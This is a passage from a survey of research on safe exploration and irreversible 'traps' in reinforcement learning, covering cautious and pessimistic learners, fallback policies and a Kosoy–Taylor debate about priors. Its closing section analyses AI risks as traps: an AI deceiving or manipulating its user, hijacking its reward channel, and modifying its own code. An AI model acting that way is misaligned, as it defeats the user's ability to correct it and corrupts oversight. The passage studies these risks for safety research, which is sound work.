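Liaw and Plaut first prove that a learner that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Suppose committing earns 1 minus the distance, and the distance is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected distance, so the expected distance is infinite. Abstaining would have lost nothing, so the expected regret of the first commitment is infinite too. The result holds for every distribution with an infinite expected distance, and for learners that commit in the first round only with some fixed probability. Standard bandit algorithms are vulnerable because they begin by trying every action, whatever the input.

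Their second theorem shows that caution can also fail. Suppose L is 1 and every input in a run of T rounds lies at distance T. Committing always earns 1 in one environment and 1 − T in the other. Until its first commitment, the learner receives the same observations in both environments, so the probability p that it ever commits is the same.

- In the bad environment, the first commitment loses T − 1, so expected regret is at least p(T − 1).
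- In the good environment, a learner that never commits loses T, so expected regret is at least (1 − p)T.

The two regrets sum to at least T − 1, so one of them is at least (T − 1)/2. As in the earlier example with a known action and an untried one, having a safe action does not guarantee sublinear regret.

### Learning inside a trusted region

The second theorem needs inputs that move farther away as the run gets longer. If the distribution stays fixed, Liaw and Plaut can guarantee sublinear regret with the following algorithm.

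1. It draws a ball of radius ln T around the origin and divides it into small cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)).
2. It abstains on every input outside these cubes.
3. Inside a cube, it commits until the average reward there is clearly negative, allowing for noise and for variation within the cube. It then abstains in that cube for the rest of the run.

For a million rounds and one-dimensional inputs, the radius is 13.8 and the cubes are about 2,800 intervals of width 0.01. If L is 1, the learner can lose at most about 14 units from a single commitment in this region. It can therefore explore there freely, committing wherever it has not yet seen evidence of harm.

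The width of the cubes balances two losses. Where the average reward is barely negative, the learner may never detect the harm, and it may lose about one cube width per round, or 10,000 units in a million rounds. Narrower cubes would reduce this loss, but the learner would have to test more of them. At the chosen width, testing also costs about 10,000 units, ignoring constants and logarithms. The full bound on expected regret is of order

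> (L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T)

where σ measures the noise. The last term is the reward the learner may miss by abstaining outside the ball, at most 1 per round. The probability in it tends to zero for any fixed distribution, so average regret does too.

This can take a long time. In one dimension, with L + σ² equal to 1 and constants ignored, the first term exceeds the greatest possible reward until the run reaches about 25 million rounds. The second term shrinks slowly if extreme inputs are common. Under a standard Cauchy distribution, for example, 4.6% of inputs lie outside the ball in a run of a million rounds, and 2.3% in a run of a trillion.

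Liaw and Plaut also ran simulations of up to 500,000 rounds, with ten runs per setting. They drew inputs from either a normal or a Cauchy distribution, and the reward for committing was either 1 everywhere or 1 minus the input's distance from the origin. The cautious algorithm did well in all four combinations. A standard bandit algorithm did well in three, but had very high regret with Cauchy inputs and rewards that fell with distance. Under normal inputs, extreme cases were too rare for caution to matter. Liaw and Plaut offer these tests as illustrations, and found no other risk-sensitive algorithm that allowed a fair comparison.

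The algorithm must know L and the noise level. The model also contains no traps in the strict sense, because each round starts afresh. Losing a million units ruins a run of a million rounds but hardly matters over 10¹² rounds. Liaw and Plaut note this limitation and suggest studying inescapable states instead.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent for environments that may contain traps and whose behavior may depend on the entire history. The agent starts with a prior over a countable set of possible environments and updates it by Bayes' rule. A number β between 0 and 1 sets how pessimistic the agent is. At each step, it lists environments from the most to the least probable until their total probability exceeds β. It then finds each policy's lowest expected reward across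 the listed environments and chooses the policy for which this is highest.

Suppose a known action earns 1/2 per step, and an untried action has a 99% chance of earning 1 per step forever and a 1% chance of earning 0 forever. With β at 0.95, the list contains only the good case, so the agent prefers the untried action, but raising β to 0.995 adds the bad case to the list, and the agent then prefers the known action.

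An agent this cautious might never discover anything, so Cohen and Hutter add an advisor. The agent has beliefs about the advisor's policy as well as the environment. At each step, it draws one policy and one environment from these beliefs and computes how much that policy would earn in that environment. The advisor chooses the action if this amount exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if the worst-case value is zero. In the Heaven or Hell problem, an agent with both cases on its list therefore asks for help.

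Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's prior includes the true environment and the advisor's true policy, and that the rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some positive minimum. They prove three main results.

- With probability 1, the expected future reward of the agent's own policy eventually comes arbitrarily close to the advisor's or exceeds it, measured from the current history.
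- With probability 1, the probability of asking for help tends to zero.
- For any event that is simple enough to compute, the probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time tends to zero as β tends to 1. The advisor may still cause it.

The third result, about "unprecedented events", covers catastrophes that nobody has described to the agent. The argument uses an imagined environment that is identical to the true one, except that all reward ends if the event happens. Until then, evidence can't distinguish the two. If β is high enough, the imagined environment stays on the agent's list, so causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent chooses something else or defers.

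If the imagined environment has prior probability w, the chance that the agent ever causes the event first is at most (1 − β)/w. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99999999. Choosing β this way also requires estimating w, which is difficult for a danger nobody has thought of. Cohen and Hutter note that letting the advisor act for an initial period could greatly increase the probability of the true environment. The probability of the imagined one would rise in proportion.

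They give no regret bound, since traps make one impossible in environments this general. Their guarantee about reward measures the agent's performance from its current situation, so it can hold even if an advisor has led the agent into a trap. The agent is also computationally intractable unless the set of environments is very simple.

### Going only where return is possible

Another form of caution lets the learner explore new places if it can probably get back. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, compare this to a novice pilot who keeps a model helicopter low enough to land safely at any moment. They call a policy δ-safe if an agent recalled at a random time can return home with probability at least δ.

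The agent needs a single return plan that works given what it knows. Suppose a rover enters a valley where one of two roads leads out and the other leaves it stuck. A way back exists, but if the rover cannot tell which road is right, it returns with probability only 1/2, so entering is not 0.9-safe.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. They therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check, which replaces the possible MDPs with a single average one and adds a penalty wherever they differ on an action's effects. The agent first computes the best way home from every state, then the most informative exploration policy that meets the condition. Every policy that passes is δ-safe, but the method also rejects some safe policies because it can overestimate risk. In one example, its estimate is twice the true risk.

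They tested the method in a simulation of a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so a crater could trap it. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured by entropy, in 15,000 steps.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in entropy | Relative to unrestricted exploration |
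|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 2.4 times |
| 90% | 12,660 | 3.9 times |
| 70% | 35,975 | 11.2 times |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1 |

The unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious rover in the table learned more. But a requirement of 100% made exploration impossible. The procedure also treats the rover's current position as home each time it replans. It therefore limits the risk of each plan, but these risks can add up over a run.

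Later work reduced the computation and the prior knowledge needed. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) deals with environments without randomness. It starts from a set of places known to be safe and gradually expands it, much as in Kosoy's expanding safety envelope. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021) trains an agent to use the order of events to estimate which actions are reversible. If vases go from whole to broken but never from broken to whole, breaking one is probably irreversible. This method requires no prior knowledge of the environment, but the training data must include some irreversible events, and the agent cannot learn about a danger that is absent from that data.

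### Falling back on a conservative policy

Many engineers can train a policy that is safe but slow, using a simulator or recorded data. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use such a policy as both a fallback and a guide. Their algorithm, SOOPER, receives rewards and separate costs, such as penalties for collisions, and must keep the expected total cost of each episode within a budget.

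Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the fallback policy. If the total is below the budget, it takes the action; otherwise, the fallback policy takes over. With a budget of 25 and a cost so far of 15, for example, SOOPER would take an action with an estimated further cost of 8 but not one with an estimate of 12 (ignoring discounting).

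Between episodes, SOOPER trains in a model learned from its data. A simulated run ends wherever the fallback would take over, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback would earn from there. So it learns to avoid needing the fallback when it can safely do better. The agent also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain situations, which leads it to collect data that reduce the pessimism and allow it to show that more policies are safe.

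The theory rests on several assumptions:

- The fallback policy meets the cost limit in every environment the agent initially considers plausible.
- With high probability, the true environment remains among the plausible ones as the agent learns.
- Effects, rewards and costs change smoothly, with known limits on how fast they change, and the random noise is Gaussian.
- The environment's dynamics are regular enough for the agent to generalize from limited data.

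Under these assumptions, Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER meets the cost limit in every episode. Its total regret over N episodes, compared with the best policy that meets the limit, is at most of order Γ^(7/2) · √N. Γ measures how much the agent could learn about the environment from its data. It grows with N, so the bound is sublinear only if Γ grows more slowly than about N^(1/7).

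In five simulated tasks, the researchers trained the fallback policy in a version of the environment that differed from the one used for testing. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit in all five, and in each task it performed at least as well as every other method that also met the limit. The researchers then trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tires. Averaged over five training runs, SOOPER earned about twice as much reward as the fallback policy while meeting the cost limit throughout.

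Another test shows how much the fallback can help learning. The researchers halved the radius of the target in a navigation task. Agents that learned from scratch failed to master it within 200 episodes. An agent that started from a policy trained on the larger target, but whose only response to danger was to brake, stayed safe and improved slowly. SOOPER, which also used the trained policy as its fallback, learned faster.

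These results do not cover an irreversible accident in a single continuous run, because the agent starts again after each episode and the limit applies to expected cost. If a crash has a cost of 100 and the budget is 1, a policy that crashes in 1% of episodes still stays within the budget. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets and stricter limits on particular states as future work.

### Whether a safe fallback assumes too much

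The proof for two environments assumes that the learner does not know a safe fallback, so these methods do not refute it. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm also needs the Lipschitz condition and a fixed distribution of inputs, and SOOPER needs known limits on how fast the environment can change. Liaw and Plaut report that earlier methods with a fallback generally assume a limit on the harm at each step and a known safety margin in the fallback policy, which lets the learner take some risks without exceeding its limit.

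Liaw and Plaut accept that the learner needs some extra knowledge, because the Heaven or Hell problem rules out any meaningful guarantee without it. They argue that their requirement is modest compared with a full description of what is safe. That seems right for a drone in its depot, where doing nothing is an option, but a drone in the air cannot simply stop.

A complete fallback policy applies more widely than an emergency stop because it can include flying home and landing. Wendl and colleagues criticize an earlier method for assuming an emergency stop that works in any state. Their own approach requires someone to produce a fallback policy that is safe in every plausible environment. If the simulator or data omit a real danger, that policy may be unsafe and the guarantee no longer applies.

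### What caution gives up

A learner that stays with known actions may miss much better ones. Cohen and Hutter's theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent also avoids causing a beneficial event that has never happened before. As the pessimism parameter β tends to 1, the agent almost certainly never takes an action that its advisor would never take, provided such actions are simple enough to identify. The agent is therefore unlikely to find the best option if its advisor never tries it.

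Cohen and Hutter reply that an agent can outperform its advisor using only actions the advisor sometimes takes. In their example, the advisor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and another with reward 1/2, for an average reward of 3/4. They prove that the agent chooses the better action more than half the time in the long run, however pessimistic it is. They also expect a 99% pessimistic agent to exploit any pattern that its observations make more than 99% certain, and they suspect people miss such patterns very often. This argument is informal, and they leave comparisons in complex environments to experiments.

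Liaw and Plaut call the reward lost outside the trusted region the "price of caution." A learner loses at most one unit per round by abstaining but could lose any amount by committing. In their second theorem, they prove that no learner can always avoid both losses. Incautious exploration can also miss opportunities, as in the Mars simulation, where a rover stuck in a crater discovers nothing more.

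*Safety cases for Pessimism*, which shares an author with the 2020 paper, suggests making an agent pessimistic only about certain questions, so that it is freer to pursue unfamiliar gains. For instance, an agent with examples of truths and lies could assume the worst about whether it is lying and accept ordinary risks elsewhere. But someone would have to specify which questions call for pessimism, whereas the original agent was meant to avoid even dangers that nobody had specified.

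## Must success hold in each world, and can dangers be foreseen?

Every response to traps so far either weakens the guarantee or assumes something about the environment. In 2018, Kosoy and Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, debated which approach makes more sense for an agent in our world. They disagreed on whether an intelligent agent must do well in each environment of some class or only on average over a prior. They also disagreed on whether we can learn about our world's dangers before we meet them.

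Kosoy's test case was the two-button Heaven or Hell problem, with an added rule that anyone who presses neither button within a minute goes to Hell. Refusing to choose is therefore as bad as choosing wrongly. Since no learnable class contains both versions of the problem, Kosoy asked which assumption would exclude one of them. Taylor replied that we should keep both and give up the guarantee.

### Taylor's case for a well-chosen prior

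Taylor proposed an agent more like AIXI, which maximizes expected utility under a fixed prior but is not guaranteed to do well in every environment in a broad class.

Taylor argued that asymptotic optimality can apply to bounded optimization problems but not to steering a civilization. (In this exchange, the term included both Lattimore and Hutter's standard and regret that vanishes in each environment as γ tends to 1.) A delivery company can test each route a hundred times because it loses only an afternoon on a bad one, but a civilization cannot test its nuclear weapons policies this way. Taylor did not expect any asymptotically optimal agent to be useful and also have a decent chance of avoiding very bad outcomes.

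A theorem by Cohen and colleagues later supported this for agents that must become optimal in every computable environment, because such agents have to keep trying dangerous plans. The theorem does not cover an agent with vanishing regret over a narrower class of environments, and such an agent may be able to avoid every trap in that class.

Taylor accepted that specifying the right prior directly is hard. Learning theory might help by suggesting which prior to use, or which other kind of algorithm would work well in our world. But Taylor did not expect learning theory alone to produce an algorithm that people would be happy to trust with big decisions.

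### Kosoy's case that success should not be a coincidence

Kosoy considered dropping regret bounds from the definition of intelligence and requiring only that an agent be close to Bayes-optimal. Regret bounds would still be useful for proving that an AI system had acquired human knowledge and values. Kosoy thought dropping them from the definition was probably the wrong approach, partly because Bayes-optimality seemed too hard to compute when there are traps, which the NP-hardness results later confirmed.

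Kosoy's other reason was that a theory of intelligence should explain why intelligent agents outcompete agents that rely on instinct, and how general intelligence evolved in a rather restricted environment. Both facts are easier to explain if intelligence works in all or most environments. If it only works well on average over a very broad collection of environments, it might still fail in ours. People who fear a hostile AI system also expect it to be dangerous in this universe, not just in other possible ones. For Kosoy, a theory misses part of what intelligence means if it makes an agent's success in our world a coincidence.

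Kosoy also pointed out that humans evolved in prehistoric surroundings but managed to land on the Moon. This would be very surprising if evolution had produced only a set of unrelated tricks for prehistoric problems. A simple, general algorithm would explain the success, and trial and error is more likely to find a simple algorithm than a complex one. One commenter suggested that intelligence might instead consist of many innovations, each slightly helpful across a fairly broad range of tasks. This would also make the Moon landing less surprising, so the example does not prove that intelligence has a simple core.

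### Bayesian paranoia

Kosoy's most concrete objection to a purely Bayesian standard is the problem of "Bayesian paranoia." Suppose an agent thinks that lifting its left arm could plausibly send it to Hell. It never lifts the arm, so it never learns that doing so is harmless. The Hell hypothesis is fairly simple, so a prior that favors simple hypotheses may give it substantial weight.

For example, suppose the agent earns 0.9 per step with its arm down. Lifting the arm leads either to 1 per step forever or to 0 per step forever, and the agent gives the bad case a probability of 11%. Lifting it would therefore earn 0.89 per step on average, so the Bayes-optimal policy is to keep it down. This provides no new evidence, so the probability stays at 11%. If lifting the arm is in fact harmless, the agent loses a tenth of the attainable reward even though it acted optimally given its beliefs.

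Leike and Hutter proved that a bad prior can make an agent like AIXI follow almost any computable policy in this way. Such a prior adds one environment to the agent's ordinary beliefs. This environment matches those beliefs as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, and gives a reward of 0 forever after any departure. Suppose it has 100 times the combined weight of the ordinary beliefs. A departure then earns at most 1/101 of the maximum reward on average, so the agent keeps to the policy as long as it expects to earn at least 1% of the maximum by doing so. Experience never corrects the prior, because the added environment and the ordinary beliefs make the same predictions until the agent departs.

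An advisor can break the deadlock by lifting the arm for the agent. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents its advisor as protection against both Bayesian paranoia and traps.

People can also miss out on learning by being too cautious. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, Liquin and Gopnik tested children and adults on a task in which seeking immediate reward and avoiding losses can hinder learning. Children explored more and learned more. The researchers call such a task a "learning trap," but the mistake is excessive caution, not an irreversible action.

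### Whether evolution answers the objection

Taylor replied that an agent's success in our world need not be a coincidence, because evolution selects the prior. Evolution tries many simple priors. An animal too paranoid to leave its burrow would starve before it could pass on that paranoia. The surviving animals could have priors that work well here, even if those priors would do badly in many other possible worlds.

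This explanation works well for dangers that kill one animal at a time. When one animal eats a poisonous berry, the rest of the species survives, and selection favors those that avoid the berry. But selection cannot adapt a species to a danger that would kill all its members at once, because the species either never meets that danger or dies out when it does. Evolution may therefore give animals sensible beliefs about berries and predators but not about unprecedented catastrophes.

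The exchange also raised the question of why a good simple prior exists, since selection explains only why evolution would find one if it exists. An agent with unlimited computing power could be born knowing the laws of physics, provided they are simple enough. A real animal could not use those laws to predict what a predator will do next, so it needs a prior that is both simple and usable with limited computation.

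Kosoy expected evolution's prior to be a lossy compression of physics that gives the true environment a high probability. The prior would also have to be approximately learnable, because otherwise assigning that high probability would not lead to good performance. Requiring learnability brings back a regret guarantee, but only for the prior that evolution selected.

As shown earlier, the two standards conflict for a countable class only if the prior is not learnable, which narrows the disagreement about averages.

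Kosoy's position would be much stronger if someone found a natural prior that is broad enough to include realistic models of our world and for which an efficient algorithm has vanishing regret. A proof that every sufficiently realistic prior contains traps no agent can detect in time would favor Taylor's position. Researchers could also select agents in a narrow range of environments and test them in very different ones. If the agents succeeded broadly, their success would call for the kind of explanation Kosoy wants. If they failed outside the original range, this would suggest that selection had merely fitted the prior to that range. Even then, whether to call an agent intelligent when it only does well on average would remain partly a choice of definition.

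### How humanity could have avoided traps

Kosoy compares children to learners that explore a great deal while trusting an advisor, their parent, to keep them out of traps. Parents learned about many of those traps from earlier generations, and evolution supplied some knowledge through genes. But if we think of humanity as a single agent with no outside advisor, we still have to explain how it has avoided traps.

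Kosoy's first hypothesis was that humanity lives in a relatively favorable environment, where one person or a small group can't easily lead all of humanity into a trap, and large numbers of people rarely coordinate on trying something unusual at the same time. Human history is then roughly like a series of episodes, each one a human life. Kosoy speculated that this does not bode well for surviving the risks of AI.

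A guarantee could limit how far a learner may depart from a baseline policy, such as ordinary human behavior. Suppose the baseline has a 0.1% chance of entering a trap during a run, and the learner may not make any course of events more than 20 times as likely as the baseline does. The learner's chance of entering a trap is then at most 2%.

Taylor objected that people avoid traps by thinking as well as by learning, and that principles of thinking generalize better than learning theory can prove. Kosoy replied that "learning" here means only that the environment is unknown at the start. The learner may reason in any way, but a theory still has to specify the environments in which that reasoning succeeds.

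### The layered condition

Kosoy then suggested a more detailed condition, in which a series of increasingly powerful learners explores the environment.

1. The first learner, A₀, enters traps at a rate of at most ε₀ per step.
2. A₀ runs for T₀ steps, with ε₀T₀ much smaller than 1. A₁ then takes over, uses what A₀ observed, and enters traps at a rate of at most ε₁.
3. A₂ later takes over from A₁ on the same terms, and so on.

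Kosoy's example of such a series is evolution, then humanity, then individuals or small groups, and perhaps then advanced AI. Each learner inherits knowledge from the one before and applies more optimization pressure. The learners could also be stages in one agent's exploration, like the pump speeds described earlier.

As with the risks per step discussed earlier, the total risk across all stages must stay small, not just the risk of each stage.

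### Extinctions, ozone, nuclear war and early experiments

Kosoy observed that in billions of years of evolution, no gene sequence has destroyed all life on Earth, and saw little explanation except that large-scale destruction is hard to cause. Taylor pointed out that most species have gone extinct, and also would not accept an outcome in which 99% of people died, even if the survivors could rebuild.

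Part of this disagreement is about whose losses count. Extinction is permanent for a species, while life as a whole may recover. The survival of life as a whole is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be here to discuss it if life had destroyed itself. Evidence from the extinction of other species does not have this problem, because people can observe and count those extinctions.

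Taylor's second example was chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Dealing with them took scientific and political knowledge that nobody is born with or could discover alone in a lifetime. Kosoy thought this was compatible with treating lives as episodes, since people use knowledge from earlier generations. Taylor answered that recording history and building models are not reinforcement learning. Kosoy considered this too literal, because the comparison was about the kind of performance guarantee, not the algorithm.

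Kosoy also thought the ozone case was weak evidence against a favorable environment. CFCs do not make it easy for a small group to destroy humanity, and as far as Kosoy knew, people acted only after some damage was apparent. But the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned of the danger in 1974, and the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals two years later. Chemists therefore did foresee the danger from laboratory work, as the layered condition requires, but the damage was also gradual enough for people to measure it and respond.

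Nuclear war leaves much less room for correction. Taylor argued that preventing it takes continual thought, and that we cannot fully explore our current stage, since this would include starting wars to test theories of deterrence and nuclear winter. Kosoy replied that the condition requires a good learner to explore the current stage without starting a nuclear war, because earlier stages have already taught us that it is a bad idea.

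Kosoy's reply works for the choice of whether to start a war, but it is less convincing for the choice of how to prevent one. Two deterrence policies may both look sensible until a crisis, and a wrong choice could be impossible to correct. Past crises provide some evidence, but a reliable statistical comparison would require going through more of them.

Early physics experiments are Kosoy's main example of justified optimism. When scientists first experimented with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions, they arguably did not know enough to rule out destroying the world, but they had few other ways to make progress. People began to worry about such experiments only when they knew enough to identify specific dangers. During the Manhattan Project, Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set off a fusion reaction that would spread through the atmosphere, but physicists calculated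 that it would not.

Kosoy's other example is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, which also raised fears of a catastrophe. A safety review noted that cosmic rays have bombarded the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. In both cases people could assess a danger without exposing themselves to it. The earlier experimenters had no comparable assurance. Their good record may mean that the world has few traps, but if one of their experiments had destroyed it, there would again be nobody to record the failure.

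### Optimism as a principle of rationality

This record led Kosoy to suspect that a degree of optimism is part of what we mean by rationality. Kosoy mentioned related work by Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter, but was not convinced by their formalism. Sunehag and Hutter proposed axioms of rational choice that permit optimism, because an agent needs it to explore systematically.

In the simplest case, the agent applies the optimistic method described earlier to a finite list of deterministic environments, one of which is the true one. It removes an environment when an observation contradicts it, and it can make serious errors only shortly before a contradiction. With 100 environments and γ = 0.9, there can be at most 99 contradictions. Each follows at most 44 steps on which the agent's value falls more than 1% short of the best possible, so there are at most 4,356 such steps in total.

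An agent of this kind lifts its arm at once, so it does not suffer from Bayesian paranoia. But the bound compares its performance only with what it can still achieve from its current position. If lifting the arm leads to Hell, the agent loses everything but makes only one error. Sunehag and Hutter acknowledged that an agent can meet bounds like this while doing things it obviously should not.

Kosoy sketched another approach, which puts the optimism into the prior. It reduces the weight of any hypothesis under which the agent would have high regret:

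> New weight = original weight × e^(−β × regret) / normalizing constant

Here β sets the degree of optimism. The agent's policy depends on the new weights, and the regrets depend on the policy, so we have to find weights and a policy that are consistent with each other. Kosoy also lets the policy make occasional random errors, so that hypotheses under which small errors are fatal lose weight too.

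In the arm example, with β = 5 and no random errors, lifting the arm is one solution. The agent's regret is then 0.9 in the bad case and 0 in the good one, so the probability of the bad case falls from 11% to about 0.1%, and at these odds lifting the arm is the best choice. Keeping the arm down is also a solution. Regret is then 0 in the bad case and 0.1 in the good one, so the probability of the bad case rises to 17%, which gives the agent even more reason to keep its arm down. Kosoy suggested possibly allowing only Pareto-efficient solutions, those that no other solution improves on. This would favor lifting the arm, which has an average regret of about 0.001, compared with 0.08 for keeping it down.

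In both solutions, the agent changes its beliefs without observing anything. Taylor called the proposal a hack for a similar reason, because the agent assumes that the world is generally benign without knowing why. Taylor compared this to assuming that objects end up lower than expected instead of having a theory of gravity.

### Physical reasons for recoverability

Taylor suggested starting from features of our universe that make many traps avoidable.

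- The laws of physics are the same throughout space and time, so an experiment in one place is informative about others.
- The laws act locally, and most effects of an action fade away, for example into heat. Taylor counts the butterfly effect as support for this, because effects that nobody can predict can be treated statistically.
- Some small changes do have large, predictable effects, as in a computer. But agents have often built and maintained such systems, so at least some agents can understand them.
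- An earthquake has many immediate effects, but its important long-term effects come down to totals such as lost production and damaged health.
- Small things can serve as models of large ones. A city behaves in some ways like a nation.
- If there are many copies of an agent, they can try different strategies, and the successful ones can take over the resources of those that fail.
- Agents often get help from others. Parents make their children's surroundings safe, and the designers of an AI system give it a prior that they expect to be useful.

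Kosoy found these principles reasonable, and inferred from locality, dissipation and the presence of many agents that the environment is effectively reversible for humanity as a whole. A lasting source of usable energy, such as the sun, lets us repair a lot of damage, even though we cannot physically undo most events. Some permanent damage is also tolerable if it stays local and there is enough space elsewhere.

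Kosoy added the condition that nobody applies too much optimization power. Suppose one action in a billion is catastrophic. A thousand random actions have about a one in a million chance of including a catastrophic one, but a powerful optimizer may choose one on its first try if doing so serves its goal. Effective reversibility is therefore much more reassuring about accidents than about deliberate, highly optimized plans.

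Another regularity might help foresee dangers outside the region already explored. Kosoy noted that many functions in science are analytic, so their values in one region determine their values everywhere else. But a computer program can contain a rule such as "fail above speed 9," which no test at lower speeds would reveal.

Even for analytic functions, small measurement errors can grow quickly in extrapolation. If the stress on a machine is a quadratic function of its speed, exact measurements at speeds 0, 1 and 2 determine the stress at speed 10. But if each measurement may be off by 0.01, the calculated stress may be off by as much as 1.61. An agent using this method would do better to increase the machine's speed gradually and measure again along the way.

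### Does the condition only restate that the prior is learnable?

Kosoy was not sure that conditions of this kind add anything new. Suppose we require only that some baseline policy avoids traps in every environment of a class. Any learnable class meets this requirement, because we can use its successful learner as the baseline. The requirement becomes more interesting if we restrict the baseline, for example by limiting its computing power. The layered condition has the same weakness if we can choose the learners after seeing the class, since a single successful learner could serve as the only stage.

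The condition is also hard to apply to one environment at a time. A red light before an explosion is a useful warning only if the agent's other hypotheses do not predict the same light before something harmless. Whether the agent can foresee the danger therefore depends on its whole prior. Kosoy worried that saying "we will know enough by the time we face each danger" may amount to saying that the prior is learnable. It would also leave unclear what makes such a prior universal. Even what counts as a trap depends on how we divide the prior into hypotheses, as described earlier.

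Taylor's list could avoid this circularity, because locality and dissipation are claims about physics that can be stated without mentioning a learner's success. However, neither Taylor nor Kosoy derived a regret bound from them. A theorem that assumed such regularities, specified the stages in advance and bounded the total risk across them would show that the layered condition is not circular. We would then have to check whether the regularities hold closely enough in our world.

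Researchers could test the condition more directly using historical cases. For each known danger, they could check whether harmless evidence of it existed before anyone was exposed, and whether people could have understood that evidence in time. They would need to include disasters that destroyed only one community or species, because those leave observers behind. A single danger that came without warning would refute the claim that every trap is foreseeable, but not the weaker claim that unforeseeable traps are rare.

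Taylor expected our world to fail the layered condition, and objected to treating algorithms that work only under that condition as safe to run here. A roughly Bayesian agent is well defined without the condition, and Taylor thought such an agent had a good chance of avoiding very bad outcomes using what it already knows. That chance depends on its prior, so someone still has to make sure the prior covers the dangers that matter.

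## What traps mean for learning-theoretic alignment

Learning-theoretic alignment is Kosoy's programme for building AI systems with mathematical performance guarantees. If a system's reward function reflects what its user wants, a bound on regret also limits how badly the system can serve the user. Kosoy therefore treats a suitable regret bound as a kind of alignment guarantee. Kosoy set out the programme in 2018 and argued that it needs proofs because we may get only one attempt at building a highly capable AI. We would then have little experimental evidence about such a system in advance, and without a theory it is hard to know whether results from weaker systems apply to it.

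Regret guarantees that assume resets are of little use when the learner gets only one attempt. Suppose each episode is worth at most 1, and a learner's regret over N episodes is at most √N. Over a million episodes, it loses at most 0.1% of the attainable reward, but over one episode the bound is 1, so it may lose all of it.

Known bounds for learners without resets have a similar weakness, since they typically require the agent to collect data for many times as long as the environment takes to recover from the agent's actions. Kosoy considers this unsatisfactory, because an agent with a good model should be able to predict what a plan will do without first watching similar plans play out. Kosoy hoped to get better bounds from hierarchies in the world, such as the separation between fast and slow processes.

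### AI risks as traps

Kosoy regards traps as central to the risk from AI, and gives three examples:

- **Attacks on the user.** The system kills, deceives or manipulates the person who could have corrected it.
- **Corrupted channels.** The system takes control of its reward signal or its other inputs, which then no longer carry reliable information.
- **Harmful self-modification.** The system changes its own code and no longer pursues its original goals.

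We can represent any event that destroys or rewrites an agent as a move to a state with no exit. The reward in that state should be the expected value of a universe that goes on without the agent. It is not obvious how an agent could learn to anticipate such a state, because after entering one it can no longer use what it has learned.

If the reward channel can be corrupted, a learner could have low regret on the reward it observes while doing great harm. Suppose honest work is worth 0.8 per step to the user, and the observed reward is correctly 0.8. If the system hijacks the channel, it can set the observed reward to 1 forever while the real value falls to 0. Hijacking is then the best policy by observed reward, but by the user's values it is a trap that permanently loses 0.8 per step. The regret guarantee therefore has to be defined by the user's values, even though the learner can't observe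 them directly.

The two-environment proof applies to all three risks. If a change to a system's code is an improvement in one environment and fatal in another, and nothing distinguishes the environments beforehand, no algorithm does well in both. For self-modification, Kosoy suggests that the system at first only propose changes and let an advisor decide. Each proposal would come with an explanation in ordinary language, drawn from those the advisor might have written. This restriction is meant to keep the explanations honest.

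A sharp line between safe and corrupt states is also a simplification. If a system's messages weakened a user's original values by 0.1% a day, those values would be about 31% weaker after a year, even though no single message looked like a trap. Kosoy planned to replace the sharp line with degrees of corruption.

### Judging the system by what its user knows

Since no system can guarantee success in every environment, Kosoy proposes a different safety certificate, a subjective regret bound. It compares the AI with the policy that looks best given the user's own beliefs and values:

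> Subjective regret = highest expected utility of any policy − expected utility of the AI's policy

Both expectations use the user's utility function and beliefs about the world. The certificate requires this difference to tend to zero as γ tends to 1.

Suppose a user is 90% sure that the first of two buttons is the safe one. Given those beliefs, the best policy is to press it, with a 0.9 probability of survival. An AI that does so has no subjective regret, even in the 10% of cases that end in ruin. The bound guarantees that the user, given what they know now, could not have chosen a better system to run, but it does not guarantee a good outcome.

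Here the prior is divided so that each hypothesis is a possible state of the user's knowledge. What the user doesn't know about the world counts as chance, so the AI only has to learn what the user believes and wants. It may be able to find this out safely by asking.

Traps make it important for the AI to estimate the user's beliefs accurately. Suppose the user thinks the first button is safe with probability 60%, but the AI estimates the user's probability at 45% and presses the second. Its subjective regret is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2, and no later observation can repair the mistake. In a learnable environment, experience would eventually correct small differences between the AI's beliefs and the user's. Kosoy accepts that such differences matter when there are traps, though perhaps not critically.

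Kosoy's proposed method for learning the user's beliefs, Dialogic Reinforcement Learning, lets the AI ask questions in a formal language, each with an explanation that the user can check. Users may refuse to answer, contradict themselves or change their minds. The AI would therefore ask for a committed answer only when it has to take an irreversible step that depends on that answer, and would tell the user what follows from each possible answer.

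Kosoy argues that an AI tied to its user's knowledge can still do much better than the user, because a user can have beliefs about computations without being able to carry them out. For example, an engineer may trust a set of equations for the stress on a bridge but be unable to solve them. An AI that solves them still acts on the engineer's beliefs.

### Baselines from imitation and quantilization

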